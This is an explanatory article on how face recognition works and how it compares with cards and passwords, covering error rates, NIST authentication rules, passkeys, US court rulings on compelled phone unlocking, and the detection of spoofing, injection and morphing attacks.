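# Facial recognition compared with cards and passwords as a means of identification: accuracy, surveillance and control

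## What does a face recognition system do?

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) lists phone unlocking, airport checks, public surveillance and smart doorbells among the uses of face recognition. Evidence of identity is traditionally divided into three kinds: something a person has, such as an identity card; something they know, such as a password; and something they are, meaning a bodily trait such as a fingerprint, an iris or a face. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) likewise describe a password, a secret that the user memorises or records, as "something you know".

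A face recognition system measures how similar two images are, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match. Typed passwords can be checked without that decision because the characters either match the ones on record or they do not. Photographs of the same person vary with lighting, head angle, expression, glasses and age, while relatives, and sometimes strangers, look very much alike.

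### From photograph to template

The process starts with enrolment. The operator takes a reference photograph of a person, or uses one already on file, and the software turns it into a template, a list of numbers that it can compare with others. The system stores the template, and some systems also keep the photograph so that staff can check a result by eye. A stored set of faces is called a gallery. Later, a camera or a file supplies a new image, called the probe, and the software makes a template from that too.

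*Face Recognition* (Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett, 2018) describes four building blocks: detection, alignment, representation and matching. A detector finds each face and draws a box around it. Alignment then scales and crops the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in the same places in every image. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a more elaborate alignment. The DeepFace system, built largely at Facebook, located six points on the eyes, nose and mouth to straighten the picture. It then located 67 more and fitted them to a generic 3D head to turn the face to the front.

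Representation is the step that makes the template, and in current systems a neural network does it. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values (more than 120 million in DeepFace). Developers do not write rules about noses or jawlines into it. They feed it photographs labelled by person and adjust the values until its output separates one person from another. *FaceNet* (2015) set out an influential way of doing this with three photographs at a time, two of person A and one of person B. Training pushes the network towards templates for which

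distance(A₁, A₂) + margin < distance(A₁, B)

where the distance is the squared distance between two templates and the margin is a fixed gap. FaceNet's templates have 128 numbers, according to *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (2017), so each face becomes a point in a space of 128 dimensions, with pictures of one person close together.

The leading methods today mostly use angles instead. During training, the network has to assign each photograph to the right person out of thousands or millions, using the angle θ between the photograph's template and a direction that represents that person. ArcFace, a method Kim and colleagues describe, scores the correct person by cos(θ + m) rather than the cos θ of plain training. The extra angle m makes the task harder, so each person's templates end up in a tighter cluster.

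The network learns a general way of measuring faces, so the training photographs need not include the people it will later be used to recognise. An operator can enrol a new person from a single photograph without retraining the network. The numbers in a template are hard to interpret because they blend bone structure, scars, expression and signs of age, and it is difficult to say which of these produced a given match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, all in proprietary formats, and reported no prospect of a standard one. Organisations that want to share faces across different vendors' systems therefore have to share photographs rather than templates.

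### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The software compares two templates by computing a similarity score. DeepFace's basic method scaled both templates to the same length, multiplied them number by number and added up the products. Other developers use different formulas and scales, so a score can be interpreted only if its scale is known. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports the scores that several algorithms gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118, both strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which was a failed match on its scale.

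The system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it. According to Grother, the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, and that policy is a choice between two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between images of two different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

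The ten scores below are invented. Five come from pairs of images of one person and five from pairs of different people.

| Pair | People in the two images | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 0.94 | match | match | match |
| 2 | Same | 0.88 | match | match | match |
| 3 | Same | 0.83 | match | match | match |
| 4 | Same | 0.71 | match | match | no match (wrong) |
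| 5 | Same | 0.58 | match | no match (wrong) | no match (wrong) |
| 6 | Different | 0.69 | match (wrong) | match (wrong) | no match |
| 7 | Different | 0.52 | match (wrong) | no match | no match |
| 8 | Different | 0.41 | no match | no match | no match |
| 9 | Different | 0.27 | no match | no match | no match |
| 10 | Different | 0.12 | no match | no match | no match |
| | **FMR** | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
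| | **FNMR** | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes both false matches but locks out two people who should have passed. No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because pair 6 scores higher than pair 5. Real scores overlap in the same way, though far less. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) attribute low scores between images of the same person mainly to poor pictures and ageing, and high scores between different people to twins, siblings and lookalikes. Some apparent false matches are clerical errors in which a database holds one person under two identities.

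A low score can also be misleading, because it can come from two different faces or from a bad photograph of the right one. For that reason, NIST warns that these algorithms are not built to prove that two images show different people.

### Verification and identification

Verification (1:1) requires only one comparison between two images. A person claims an identity, for example by presenting a passport at a border gate, and the system compares their face with the one stored reference. Identification (1:N) compares a probe with all N faces in a gallery to find out who the person is. The person need not claim an identity or know that a search is taking place.

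Identification has its own two error rates, which are based on searches rather than the comparisons used for FMR and FNMR. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold, so a search that returns five wrong people counts once. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them, either because their score fell below the threshold or because they ranked too far down the results for anyone to look at. Grother and colleagues also count a search as a miss when the software finds no face in the probe or crashes.

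The size of the gallery matters a great deal for false positives. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, each with the same chance of a false match, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

which is close to N × FMR as long as the result is small. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system. A system with that rate searching a gallery of 1,000 people would raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of searches for people who are not there. With a million people in the gallery the figure would be 63%. Working backwards from a gallery of 12 million, Grother and colleagues calculate that to hold false alarms to one search in 400, the rate for a single comparison has to be about one in five billion. Some products organise the gallery as an index or adjust scores for its size, and for those the formula is only a rough guide.

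The score between a person's probe and their own stored image does not depend on who else is enrolled, so a larger gallery does not by itself push that score below the threshold and cause a miss. But an operator who raises the threshold to limit false alarms will miss more of the people in the gallery.

All of this assumes that some of the people searched for are not in the database, which is nearly always true. Visa offices and police forces, for example, regularly search for people who have never been in their files. NIST gives a cruise ship as a rare exception, because every passenger is enrolled and every search should return exactly one name.

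### Results above a threshold, or a fixed list

An operator can set a search to return only the faces that score at or above a threshold, or to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores, as a ranked candidate list for a person to review. Grother illustrates both with an invented search in which the eight best candidates score from 3.142 and 2.998, then 1.626, down to 0.016, and the right person ranks first. The system returns only that person if the threshold is 3.0, and all eight candidates if there is no threshold.

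Suppose the right person had never been enrolled. The search with a threshold would return nothing. The search without one would still return eight faces, headed by the stranger who scored 2.998. NIST says that a system that returns a fixed number of candidates has an FPIR of 100%, because a search for anybody who is not in the gallery will still produce a list of people who are. A name at the top of such a list means only that the software gave nobody else in the gallery a higher similarity score against the probe. The reviewer alone must judge whether the resemblance is close enough for the two faces to belong to the same person.

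Which arrangement an operator chooses depends largely on the number of searches and the staff available to check them. A gym that admits members by face sets a high threshold and needs staff only when the system turns somebody away. A watchlist, which is a gallery of people an operator wants to be alerted to, also needs a high threshold, because most of the faces checked against it belong to people who are not on it and most searches should return no match. Grother and colleagues give the example of a passport office that checks 10,000 applications a day for fraud and has the staff to review ten cases an hour. It might set its threshold for an FPIR of 2.4%, or about 240 false alarms a day, which is ten an hour around the clock. A detective with one photograph from a bank robbery has few searches to run and plenty of time for each, and will usually prefer the long list with no threshold.

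### From hand-built features to deep networks

The steps from detection to matching are older than the neural networks that now carry out most of them. In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe's system relied on people to mark the landmarks of each face by hand. In 1973 Takeo Kanade automated the whole process by measuring distances between facial features, and tested it on 20 people. In the 1990s researchers turned to the whole image. The Eigenfaces method described each face as a weighted mixture of standard face-like pictures, and later methods recorded local patterns of texture. People designed all of these features, and changes in pose or lighting easily made them unreliable. The shift to deep networks came in 2014 with DeepFace, which Taigman and colleagues trained on four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. It learned its own features and reached 97.35% accuracy, close to human performance,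 on a standard set of photographs, mostly of celebrities. Later training sets held up to 42 million images of two million people. Many were collected from the web without consent, and the creators of two well-known sets later withdrew them for that reason. NIST credits deep networks with cutting error rates roughly a hundredfold between 2010 and 2018.

### Estimating age or emotion

Software that estimates age or emotion from a face does not identify anyone. A till that estimates a customer's age, for example, needs only a picture of the face, with no gallery, reference photograph or claimed name. It would identify the customer only if it also compared the face with a gallery. NIST once tested face recognition and face analysis in a single programme but has since split it in two. Grother sums up the difference as "who is in an image" against "what about an image". Biometric Update's *NIST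 splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reports that the face recognition company Paravision welcomed the split because people commonly confuse the two.

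## How does a face differ from a card or a password?

An identity check links the person present to a record made earlier. Cards, passwords and faces make that link in different ways, and the table compares them on the points that matter in practice.

| | Photo identity card | Password | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ties it to the holder? | Possession, plus a likeness that somebody compares with the bearer | Memory, or a stored copy | The body |
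| Is it secret? | No, apart from any key inside a chip | Yes, until someone else learns it | No |
| Can the holder lend it? | Yes, though the photograph may give the borrower away | Yes, by telling someone | No, though the holder can pass a check and then hand over the unlocked device |
| Can the holder lose it? | Yes, and usually notices | Yes, by forgetting it; a thief can also copy it unnoticed | Not normally, though age, injury or surgery can change it |
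| Can the issuer replace it? | Yes, and cancel the old one | Yes, within minutes | No |
| Can others read it without consent? | Rarely, unless they get hold of the card | By watching, by trickery or by stealing a copy | Yes, with an ordinary camera and at a distance |
| Does it link records in different systems? | Yes, where organisations record the same card number | Only if the holder reuses it | Yes, wherever there are photographs to compare |

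A website cannot distinguish the owner of a password from a friend or thief who knows it. A face is much harder to pass on, so a face check can help a gym stop two people from sharing one membership in a way that a password cannot.

The same permanence is a drawback once the data is compromised. A bank can cancel a stolen card, and a user can replace a stolen password with an unrelated one. The operator of a face recognition system can delete a template and make another, but the new template comes from the same face, and anyone who had a good photograph of that face still has it. Some methods of protecting templates let an operator revoke them, but Temoshok and colleagues say that these methods have limited availability.

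Faces, cards and passwords differ most in how they can link records. Someone who wants to keep two accounts apart can use two passwords, and a card number connects only the records in which somebody wrote it down. Photographs can connect records that nobody meant to connect, because two organisations that took them for unrelated reasons can compare them years later, even if the person gave each a different name. In countries where every resident has an identity number, officials can already link records that way, and more reliably, because two numbers either match or do not. Facial recognition can also link records to people who have presented no number, such as passers-by in front of a camera, who can leave a card at home but have to cover their faces to withhold them.

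### Guessing a PIN, a password or a face

Security engineers often measure how hard something is to guess in bits. If one random attempt succeeds with probability p, then

bits = log₂(1/p)

and each extra bit halves the chance of success. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a single guess at a randomly chosen one succeeds one time in 10,000. A face check with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 gives a random stranger the same chance.

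| Check | Chance that one random attempt succeeds | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN, or face check with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Six-digit PIN, or face check with an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Random password of eight letters and digits | 1 in 62⁸, or about 218 trillion | 47.6 |

The 62 in the last row counts 26 small letters, 26 capitals and ten digits. By this measure, even at its claimed rate of one in a million, Face ID is far weaker than a short random password. The gap matters less for a lost phone. About 6,900 strangers would have to try the phone to reach an even chance of a false match at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 693,000 at one in a million. A thief usually has only one face to try, and trying it repeatedly helps little, because the same two faces tend to produce similar scores each time.

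Devices also limit the number of attempts. NIST's guidelines require a biometric check to switch off after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system meets NIST's requirements for detecting fakes. A hundred different guesses at a random four-digit PIN would succeed 1% of the time. The extra bits of a password matter most when there is no such limit. Someone who steals a website's password file can test guesses on their own computers. At ten billion guesses a second, they could try every eight-character combination in about six hours and every six-digit PIN in a ten-thousandth of a second.

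These figures make both methods look somewhat more secure than they are. People choose birthdays and simple patterns as PINs, and these are easier to guess than random ones. The FMR is an average over pairs of people, and Apple warns that a false match with Face ID is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

The comparison does not hold for an attacker who wants to get into one particular person's account, because the calculation assumes that the attacker does not know which password or face will open it. An attacker who knows whose account it is still faces 218 trillion possible random passwords, but also knows whose face is needed and may well find photographs by searching for the name. The attacker must then get a convincing copy of the face, such as a photograph or a mask, past the camera. This is called a presentation attack, and the defence depends on the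 system's ability to detect the fake.

Lowering the FMR does not protect against copies of the right face. A system that rejects 99% of the strangers it used to accept may be just as easy to fool with a good copy. Temoshok and colleagues treat resistance to fakes as a separate measurement, and recommend that fewer than 7% of test attacks succeed. A 7% chance is only 3.8 bits on the scale above, although each attempt takes the attacker far more effort than typing a PIN.

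### What NIST allows a biometric to do

NIST published the final version of its authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok et al.), in July 2025. They govern how people log in to US government systems over a network. The guidelines permit a biometric only as part of multi-factor authentication, and the other factor must be a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security key that holds a cryptographic key. A user therefore cannot log in with a face alone, or with a face and a password, because neither option includes a physical authenticator. Agencies must also offer every user an alternative that involves no biometric.

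The guidelines give several reasons. A biometric is not a secret, since others can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass, and the false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation. Biometrics are also difficult to revoke, and storing them centrally creates new privacy risks. NIST also objects that biometric comparison is probabilistic, whereas the other factors give a definite answer. This last reason is weaker than the others on its own, because a password check definitely establishes only that somebody typed the right characters.

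The guidelines require the biometric itself to have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that the requirement used to be 1 in 1,000 and attributes the change partly to better technology. A system must use one fixed threshold for everybody, so its developer has to set it for the group with the most false matches. The guidelines also recommend a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. The system could still reject the right person almost one time in twenty, which NIST considers tolerable because the person can try again or use another method.

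NIST also requires face systems to detect presentation attacks, but only recommends this for fingerprint and iris systems. It does not allow voice comparison. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate attack detection, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt.

A phone that unlocks with a face must also accept a passcode, which gives a thief two ways in. The face check does not strengthen a weak passcode, but it can help indirectly, because people who rarely have to type their passcode may be willing to choose a longer one.

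### How a phone's face check releases a passkey

NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system could affect many more people. Passkeys work this way. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys that replaces the password for one website. The private key signs messages, and the public key can check a signature but not produce one. When someone creates a passkey, their phone generates the pair, sends the public key to the website and keeps the private key.

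On an iPhone the owner has already enrolled their face, and the phone stores the template in a protected part of its hardware. Logging in then takes six steps:

1. The website generates a challenge, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the browser.
2. The browser passes on the challenge with the website's address, and the phone looks for a passkey registered to that address. A fraudulent site at a different address gets no further.
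3. Face ID projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the user's face. It measures the face's depth from the pattern, takes an infrared picture and computes a new template.
4. The phone compares the new template with the stored one. If the score reaches the threshold, the phone unlocks the private key for use. If not, the user can try again or enter the passcode.
5. The phone signs the challenge and the website's address, together with a marker that it has verified the user.
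6. The website checks the signature with the public key and logs the user in.

The website receives the signature and the marker, but no photograph or template. Criminals who break into the website can steal public keys, which do not let them log in, but no face data. A service that asks for a selfie and compares it on its own computers works quite differently, although companies may describe both as logging in with a face.

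But the website has to rely on the phone's check. The marker shows that somebody passed it, and that could be a relative who has enrolled their own face or a thief who has watched the owner type the passcode. Temoshok and colleagues address a simpler risk by requiring a biometric check separate from the one that unlocked the phone, so a passer-by who picks up an unlocked phone should not be able to log in with it. The guidelines also require the phone to erase the new face image and the data computed from it once the login is complete.

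### Photo cards and the people who check them

A photo card also depends on face matching, usually by a person. The photograph on a stolen card is useful only if somebody notices that it doesn't show the person presenting it. People easily recognise their friends and relatives, even in poor pictures, but they are much worse at deciding whether a stranger in front of them is the person in a photograph.

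For *When Seeing Should Not Be Believing* (1997), Kemp, Towell and Pike tested how well supermarket cashiers could match shoppers to photographs on credit cards, which banks were then considering. Shoppers paid six cashiers with specially made cards. Some cards carried a recent photograph of the shopper, some an older-looking or altered one, with a different hairstyle or glasses, for example, and others a photograph of a different person. The cashiers accepted 64% of the false cards when the person in the photograph resembled the shopper, and 34% when there was no particular resemblance beyond sex and ethnic background. They also rejected roughly one genuine card in ten. Six cashiers is a small sample, but they knew they were in a study and were probably more careful than on a normal shift.

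Professional experience seems to help less with matching faces than one might expect. White, Kemp and colleagues, in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the correct ones. In a second test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of service, so the researchers recommended choosing staff for their ability to match faces.

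In the terms used for software, the passport officers had an FMR of 14% and an FNMR of 6%. Comparing that 14% with NIST's limit of 0.01% would exaggerate the advantage of machines, because the researchers chose wrong photographs that looked reasonably like the person, while a vendor's FMR usually comes from comparing large numbers of people who look little alike. The harder test is still fair for passports, since a criminal with several stolen passports can use the one whose photograph looks most like them. It is also relevant to officers who review a candidate list after a police search, because the software has already picked out the lookalikes.

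Chip passports use both cryptography and face matching. Under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, the chip holds the details printed on the photo page and a digital copy of the photograph, and the issuing state signs this data digitally. At an automated gate, a reader scans the printed page and uses some of its details to open a protected connection to the chip, which makes it harder for a stranger to read a passport inside a bag. The reader then checks the signature to confirm that nobody has changed the data since the state issued the passport. Many chips can also prove that they are not copies by signing a challenge with a private key that never leaves the chip, much as a phone does with a passkey.

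To check that a passport belongs to the traveller, the gate photographs the traveller's face and compares it with the picture from the chip. If the similarity score reaches the threshold, the gate opens. Otherwise, an officer takes over. This is verification (1:1), and it does not require a central gallery because travellers bring the reference photograph with them. The design does not prevent a border agency from also keeping the new photograph or searching it against a watchlist. The chip's digital signature does not protect against a misleading photograph that the passport office has accepted, such as a morph that blends two people's faces.

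### Can police make someone unlock a phone?

In the United States, the difference between knowing a passcode and having a face or fingerprint also affects what the police can demand. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". To rely on it, a suspect must show that the authorities compelled a communication that was incriminating and testimonial. A communication is testimonial if it states a fact or discloses information. Giving a blood sample, being fingerprinted and standing in a line-up do not normally count as testimonial.

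In an analogy judges often use, Justice John Paul Stevens said the government may sometimes force a suspect to hand over the key to a strongbox, but not to reveal the combination of a safe. A passcode resembles the combination because it exists in the suspect's mind. Even so, NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, notes that courts have disagreed about whether telling the police a password is testimonial, and about biometrics too.

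In *USA v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case of a parolee who had refused to give California police his phone's passcode after they stopped him. By Payne's account, which the government accepted for the appeal, an officer grabbed his thumb while he sat handcuffed in a patrol car and used it to unlock the phone. Videos on the phone helped the police find drugs. The court held that the unlocking was not testimonial, because it required no mental effort from Payne and would have worked if he had been unconscious.

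Payne argued that a thumbprint does the same job as a passcode and deserves the same protection. The judges replied that the constitutional question is whether an act makes suspects reveal the contents of their minds, and that two acts with the same result can differ in this respect. They also rejected the idea that opening the phone proved that everything on it was his, since a phone can often store several people's biometrics. But they limited the ruling to its facts, writing that the outcome might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose which finger to use.

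Nine months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on different facts in *United States v. Brown*. Schwartz, a defendant who had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, gave an FBI agent three passwords for a phone. When they failed, the agent got him to open it with his thumb. The agent could not remember how, but the government conceded that it had compelled him. The court compared the act to answering a lie detector test or speaking a password aloud. It reasoned that by complying, Schwartz had in effect told the agent that he controlled the phone and that "the print of this specific finger is the password". Opening a phone also immediately connects the suspect with its contents, the judges said, whereas a blood sample reveals nothing until a laboratory analyses it.

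The appeals court told the trial court to decide whether the error had affected the convictions. Police1 reports that a presidential pardon ended the proceedings against Schwartz before it did.

The D.C. Circuit said its ruling was consistent with the earlier one because the police had used Payne's thumb themselves but had ordered Schwartz to open his phone. If both rulings are right, officers may be less likely to violate the Fifth Amendment by forcing a suspect's finger onto a sensor than by telling the suspect to put it there. This result follows from a rule about disclosing thoughts, but it gives little protection to someone who mainly wants to keep the phone's contents private.

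A New York appeals court followed *Brown* in June 2025. Sheriff's investigators had handcuffed a man and told him their warrant required him to unlock his phone, and he unlocked it with a fingertip. Justice Ogden (2025), in *The People of the State of New York v Spencer Manganiello*, held that unlocking the phone was testimonial. She distinguished the *Payne* case partly because Payne had already acknowledged the phone was his, and she did not decide whether investigators could have pressed the man's finger to the phone themselves. The US Supreme Court had declined to hear Payne's case in 2024, so there is still no national rule.

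All three cases concerned fingers. With a face, there is no choice among ten fingers, and an officer can hold the phone in front of it without any action by the suspect, so the reasoning in *Payne* is easier to apply. A federal magistrate judge in California took the opposite view in 2019, writing that if the authorities cannot compel a passcode, they cannot compel a "finger, thumb, iris, face, or other biometric feature" either. By default, Face ID works only if the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone, and an order to look at the screen is arguably closer to the order that Schwartz received.

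An FBI search in January 2026 showed how investigators were handling the uncertainty. Agents had a warrant for the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, in an investigation of a government contractor. RCFP's *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), from a press freedom organisation, says that they took six devices. According to The Intercept's *Washington Post Raid Is a Frightening Reminder* (2026), the warrant let agents hold a phone in front of her face or press her fingers to it, but did not let them ask which finger she used. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that *Brown* had probably influenced that limit. However, the warrant in Schwartz's own case, issued in February 2021 before the ruling, also barred agents from demanding that he identify the finger.

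By early February, the agents had not got into Natanson's iPhone. 404 Media's *FBI Couldn’t Get into WaPo Reporter’s iPhone Because It Had Lockdown Mode* attributes this to an optional setting that makes the phone harder to break into. Brodkin (2026) reports in *FBI stymied by Apple's Lockdown Mode after seizing journalist's iPhone* that the agents did open her work laptop by telling her to put her index finger on its reader. That falls somewhere between the two appeals court rulings, because the agents gave an order, as in *Brown*, but chose the finger themselves.

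Crocker wants courts to give biometric locks the same constitutional protection as passwords. *Opening Pandora's Phone*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, suggests solving the problem by reading the word "witness" more broadly, based on the amendment's text and history. The Supreme Court would have to depart from its case law to adopt this reading. For now, a specialist at the Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists to switch off biometrics when they expect a search. The Intercept gives the same advice but makes an exception for public places, where someone could look over a user's shoulder and see them type a passphrase.

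## Can a face be copied, stolen or replaced?

Pictures of most people's faces are easy to find. Grother lists social media, weddings, conferences and company websites as sources. Fingerprints and irises are harder to collect, because fingers leave only faint marks on what they touch and brown irises show clearly only in near-infrared light. Designers of face checks therefore have to assume that attackers have a good picture, and concentrate on telling a picture from a living person. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, quotes a slogan from 2001, "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts."

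An attacker with a picture of someone's face can show it to the camera, feed it into the system behind the camera, or blend it into a passport photograph. An attacker who has only a stolen template can try to compute a picture of the face from it.

### Photographs and masks shown to the camera

In a presentation attack, an impostor wants a high similarity score against one particular person. Someone trying to avoid recognition, such as a gambler banned from a casino, wants a low score against their own stored photograph, so a mask that resembles nobody in particular is enough.

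Detection software looks for signs that the camera is not viewing a live face. Some products need only an ordinary picture or video. Others flash random colours and look for the reflection on the skin, or ask the user to blink or turn their head. Specialised hardware can also help. According to Schuckers, Face ID varies the order in which it takes flat pictures and depth measurements, and projects a pattern specific to the device, which makes a recording harder to reuse.

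Testers count how many attacks the software misses and how many genuine users it wrongly flags as fakes. A developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, as with the FMR and FNMR. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), the broadest public test of passive software, covers 82 algorithms from 45 developers, run on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The table gives the best result for each type of impersonation attack in still images.

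| Attack | Attacks missed, if 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged, if 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo or screen, with its edges and the attacker's hands in view | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, filling the picture | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

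The best algorithm differed from one attack to the next, so no single product achieved all of these results. Every algorithm did worse when the edges of the photograph were out of view, so some had probably learned to detect the frame or the hands holding it. The perfect score on silicone masks comes from only 207 images, too few to rule out a true miss rate of about 1.4%. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect. Attackers can choose their method, so the last row is a better guide to security than the first two.

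Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. Ngan and colleagues did not test phones with depth sensors or systems that ask the user to move, which may do better.

A newer test for the US Department of Homeland Security did include systems that interact with the user. The best of 18 systems, an interactive one, missed no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But results varied widely, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* concludes that detecting fakes is still far less reliable than matching faces.

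Buyers can also look for certification by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires laboratories to try 14 kinds of attack with 15 test subjects. A layman could prepare six of these in under a day, for example by printing a photograph from social media. The other eight, which include paper masks and videos of a blinking face, would take a skilled person up to a week. A product for checking identity remotely passes if it accepts no more than 7% of attempts of any one kind and no more than 4% overall. For a component of a phone or similar device, the limit is 15% at the lower levels of certification and 7% at the higher ones. The test does not cover silicone masks, which Schuckers puts among attacks that need an expert and more than a week.

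The FIDO and NIST percentages are not directly comparable, because FIDO counts attacks that get through the whole system, including the comparison of faces, whereas NIST counted those that got past the check for fakes alone. Neither limit is very strict if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The true figure should be lower, because a fake that fails once will probably fail again.

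### Video fed in behind the camera

Many banks and government services let new customers prove who they are by photographing an identity document and then filming themselves. The service receives a stream of data and must assume that it came from a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces that stream, often with a virtual camera, a program that the computer or phone treats as a real one. Because the false video is never shown to a camera, it has no paper edge or screen glare for a detector to find.

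Attackers increasingly combine injection with deepfakes, realistic images or videos that AI has generated or altered. Software can now use a single photograph to put one person's face on another's in real time, so when an attacker blinks or turns on request, the swapped face does too. The swaps are still imperfect. Schuckers notes that the more closely a swap preserves the victim's identity, the harder it is to reproduce the attacker's pose and expression. In an example from the same presentation, only some frames match the victim.

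Defences check either where the video came from or what it contains. NIST's rules for enrolling people in government services, in a companion volume by Temoshok and colleagues, require both. A provider must look for virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, and phones with their built-in restrictions removed. It must also examine every image and video for signs of forgery, and protect the connection that carries them. Staff who conduct the check by video call must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between their face and the camera.

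The rules only recommend that the provider authenticate the camera, although this addresses the problem most directly. For later logins that compare faces on a central server, Temoshok and colleagues require the system to authenticate the camera or device before it captures the face. The requirements may differ because a new applicant can use any device, while an existing user can register one.

There is much less public evidence on injection attacks than on presentation attacks. NIST's test of 82 algorithms did not cover injection. The enrolment rules require remote checks to accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks, but set no such limit for injection. Providers must test their software on available forgeries and give the miss rates to agencies that ask for them. An international standard for testing, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development in June 2026, though a European specification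 exists and some vendors hold certificates under it. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that assessors can now certify services against the new NIST rules. Services certified under the old rules may wait until their next three-yearly assessment.

### Passport photographs that match two people

Suppose a man who cannot travel under his own name finds an accomplice with a clean record who looks a little like him. The accomplice applies for a passport using a morph, a photo that blends their two faces. The passport is genuine and its chip's digital signature is valid, but both men can use it at an automated gate.

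The geometry of templates helps explain why a morphed photograph can match two people. Many systems score two templates by the cosine of the angle between them, and the templates of unrelated people tend to be roughly at right angles, which gives a score near 0. A template exactly halfway between them would be 45° from each and score cos 45° = 0.71 against both, so it would match both people at a threshold of 0.5. If the accomplices look somewhat alike and their templates are only 60° apart, the halfway template scores 0.87. Real morphs are not exactly halfway, but they only have to be close enough to score above the threshold against both people. A threshold high enough to reject them would also reject many honest travellers with old photographs.

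NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures this weakness as the share of morphs that match both people whose faces were blended, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, five leading developers have markedly cut their rate of missed genuine matches over seven years but have reduced their vulnerability to morphs little, if at all. Mei Ngan, who runs the tests, hopes that work on telling twins apart will also help with morphs, since both require an algorithm to separate very similar faces.

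One of the two kinds of morph detector, the single-image detector, examines a suspect photograph alone, as a passport office must when an application arrives by post. It looks for traces of blending, such as uneven skin texture or odd shapes around the irises and nostrils, which vary with the software that made the morph. NIST reported in August 2025 that, in the best cases, such detectors catch 100% of morphs when they have been trained on morphs from the same software, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. They can catch well below 40% of morphs from unfamiliar software. Printing and scanning a photograph, a normal step in postal applications, can also hide the traces. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that most detectors of the time classified nearly every scanned photograph as a morph.

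A differential detector also has a second photograph known to be genuine, such as a live one taken at a border gate, so it can compare identities instead of searching for traces of morphing. An honest traveller's passport photograph differs from the live one because of age, lighting and expression, but a morph also contains another person's features, whatever software made it. Differential detectors therefore work better on unfamiliar morphs, and NIST puts the accuracy of the best ones at 72% to 90% across different kinds of morphing software. Progress has been quick. In 2020, the best detector had to wrongly flag 10% of genuine photographs to keep missed morphs to 16% or less.

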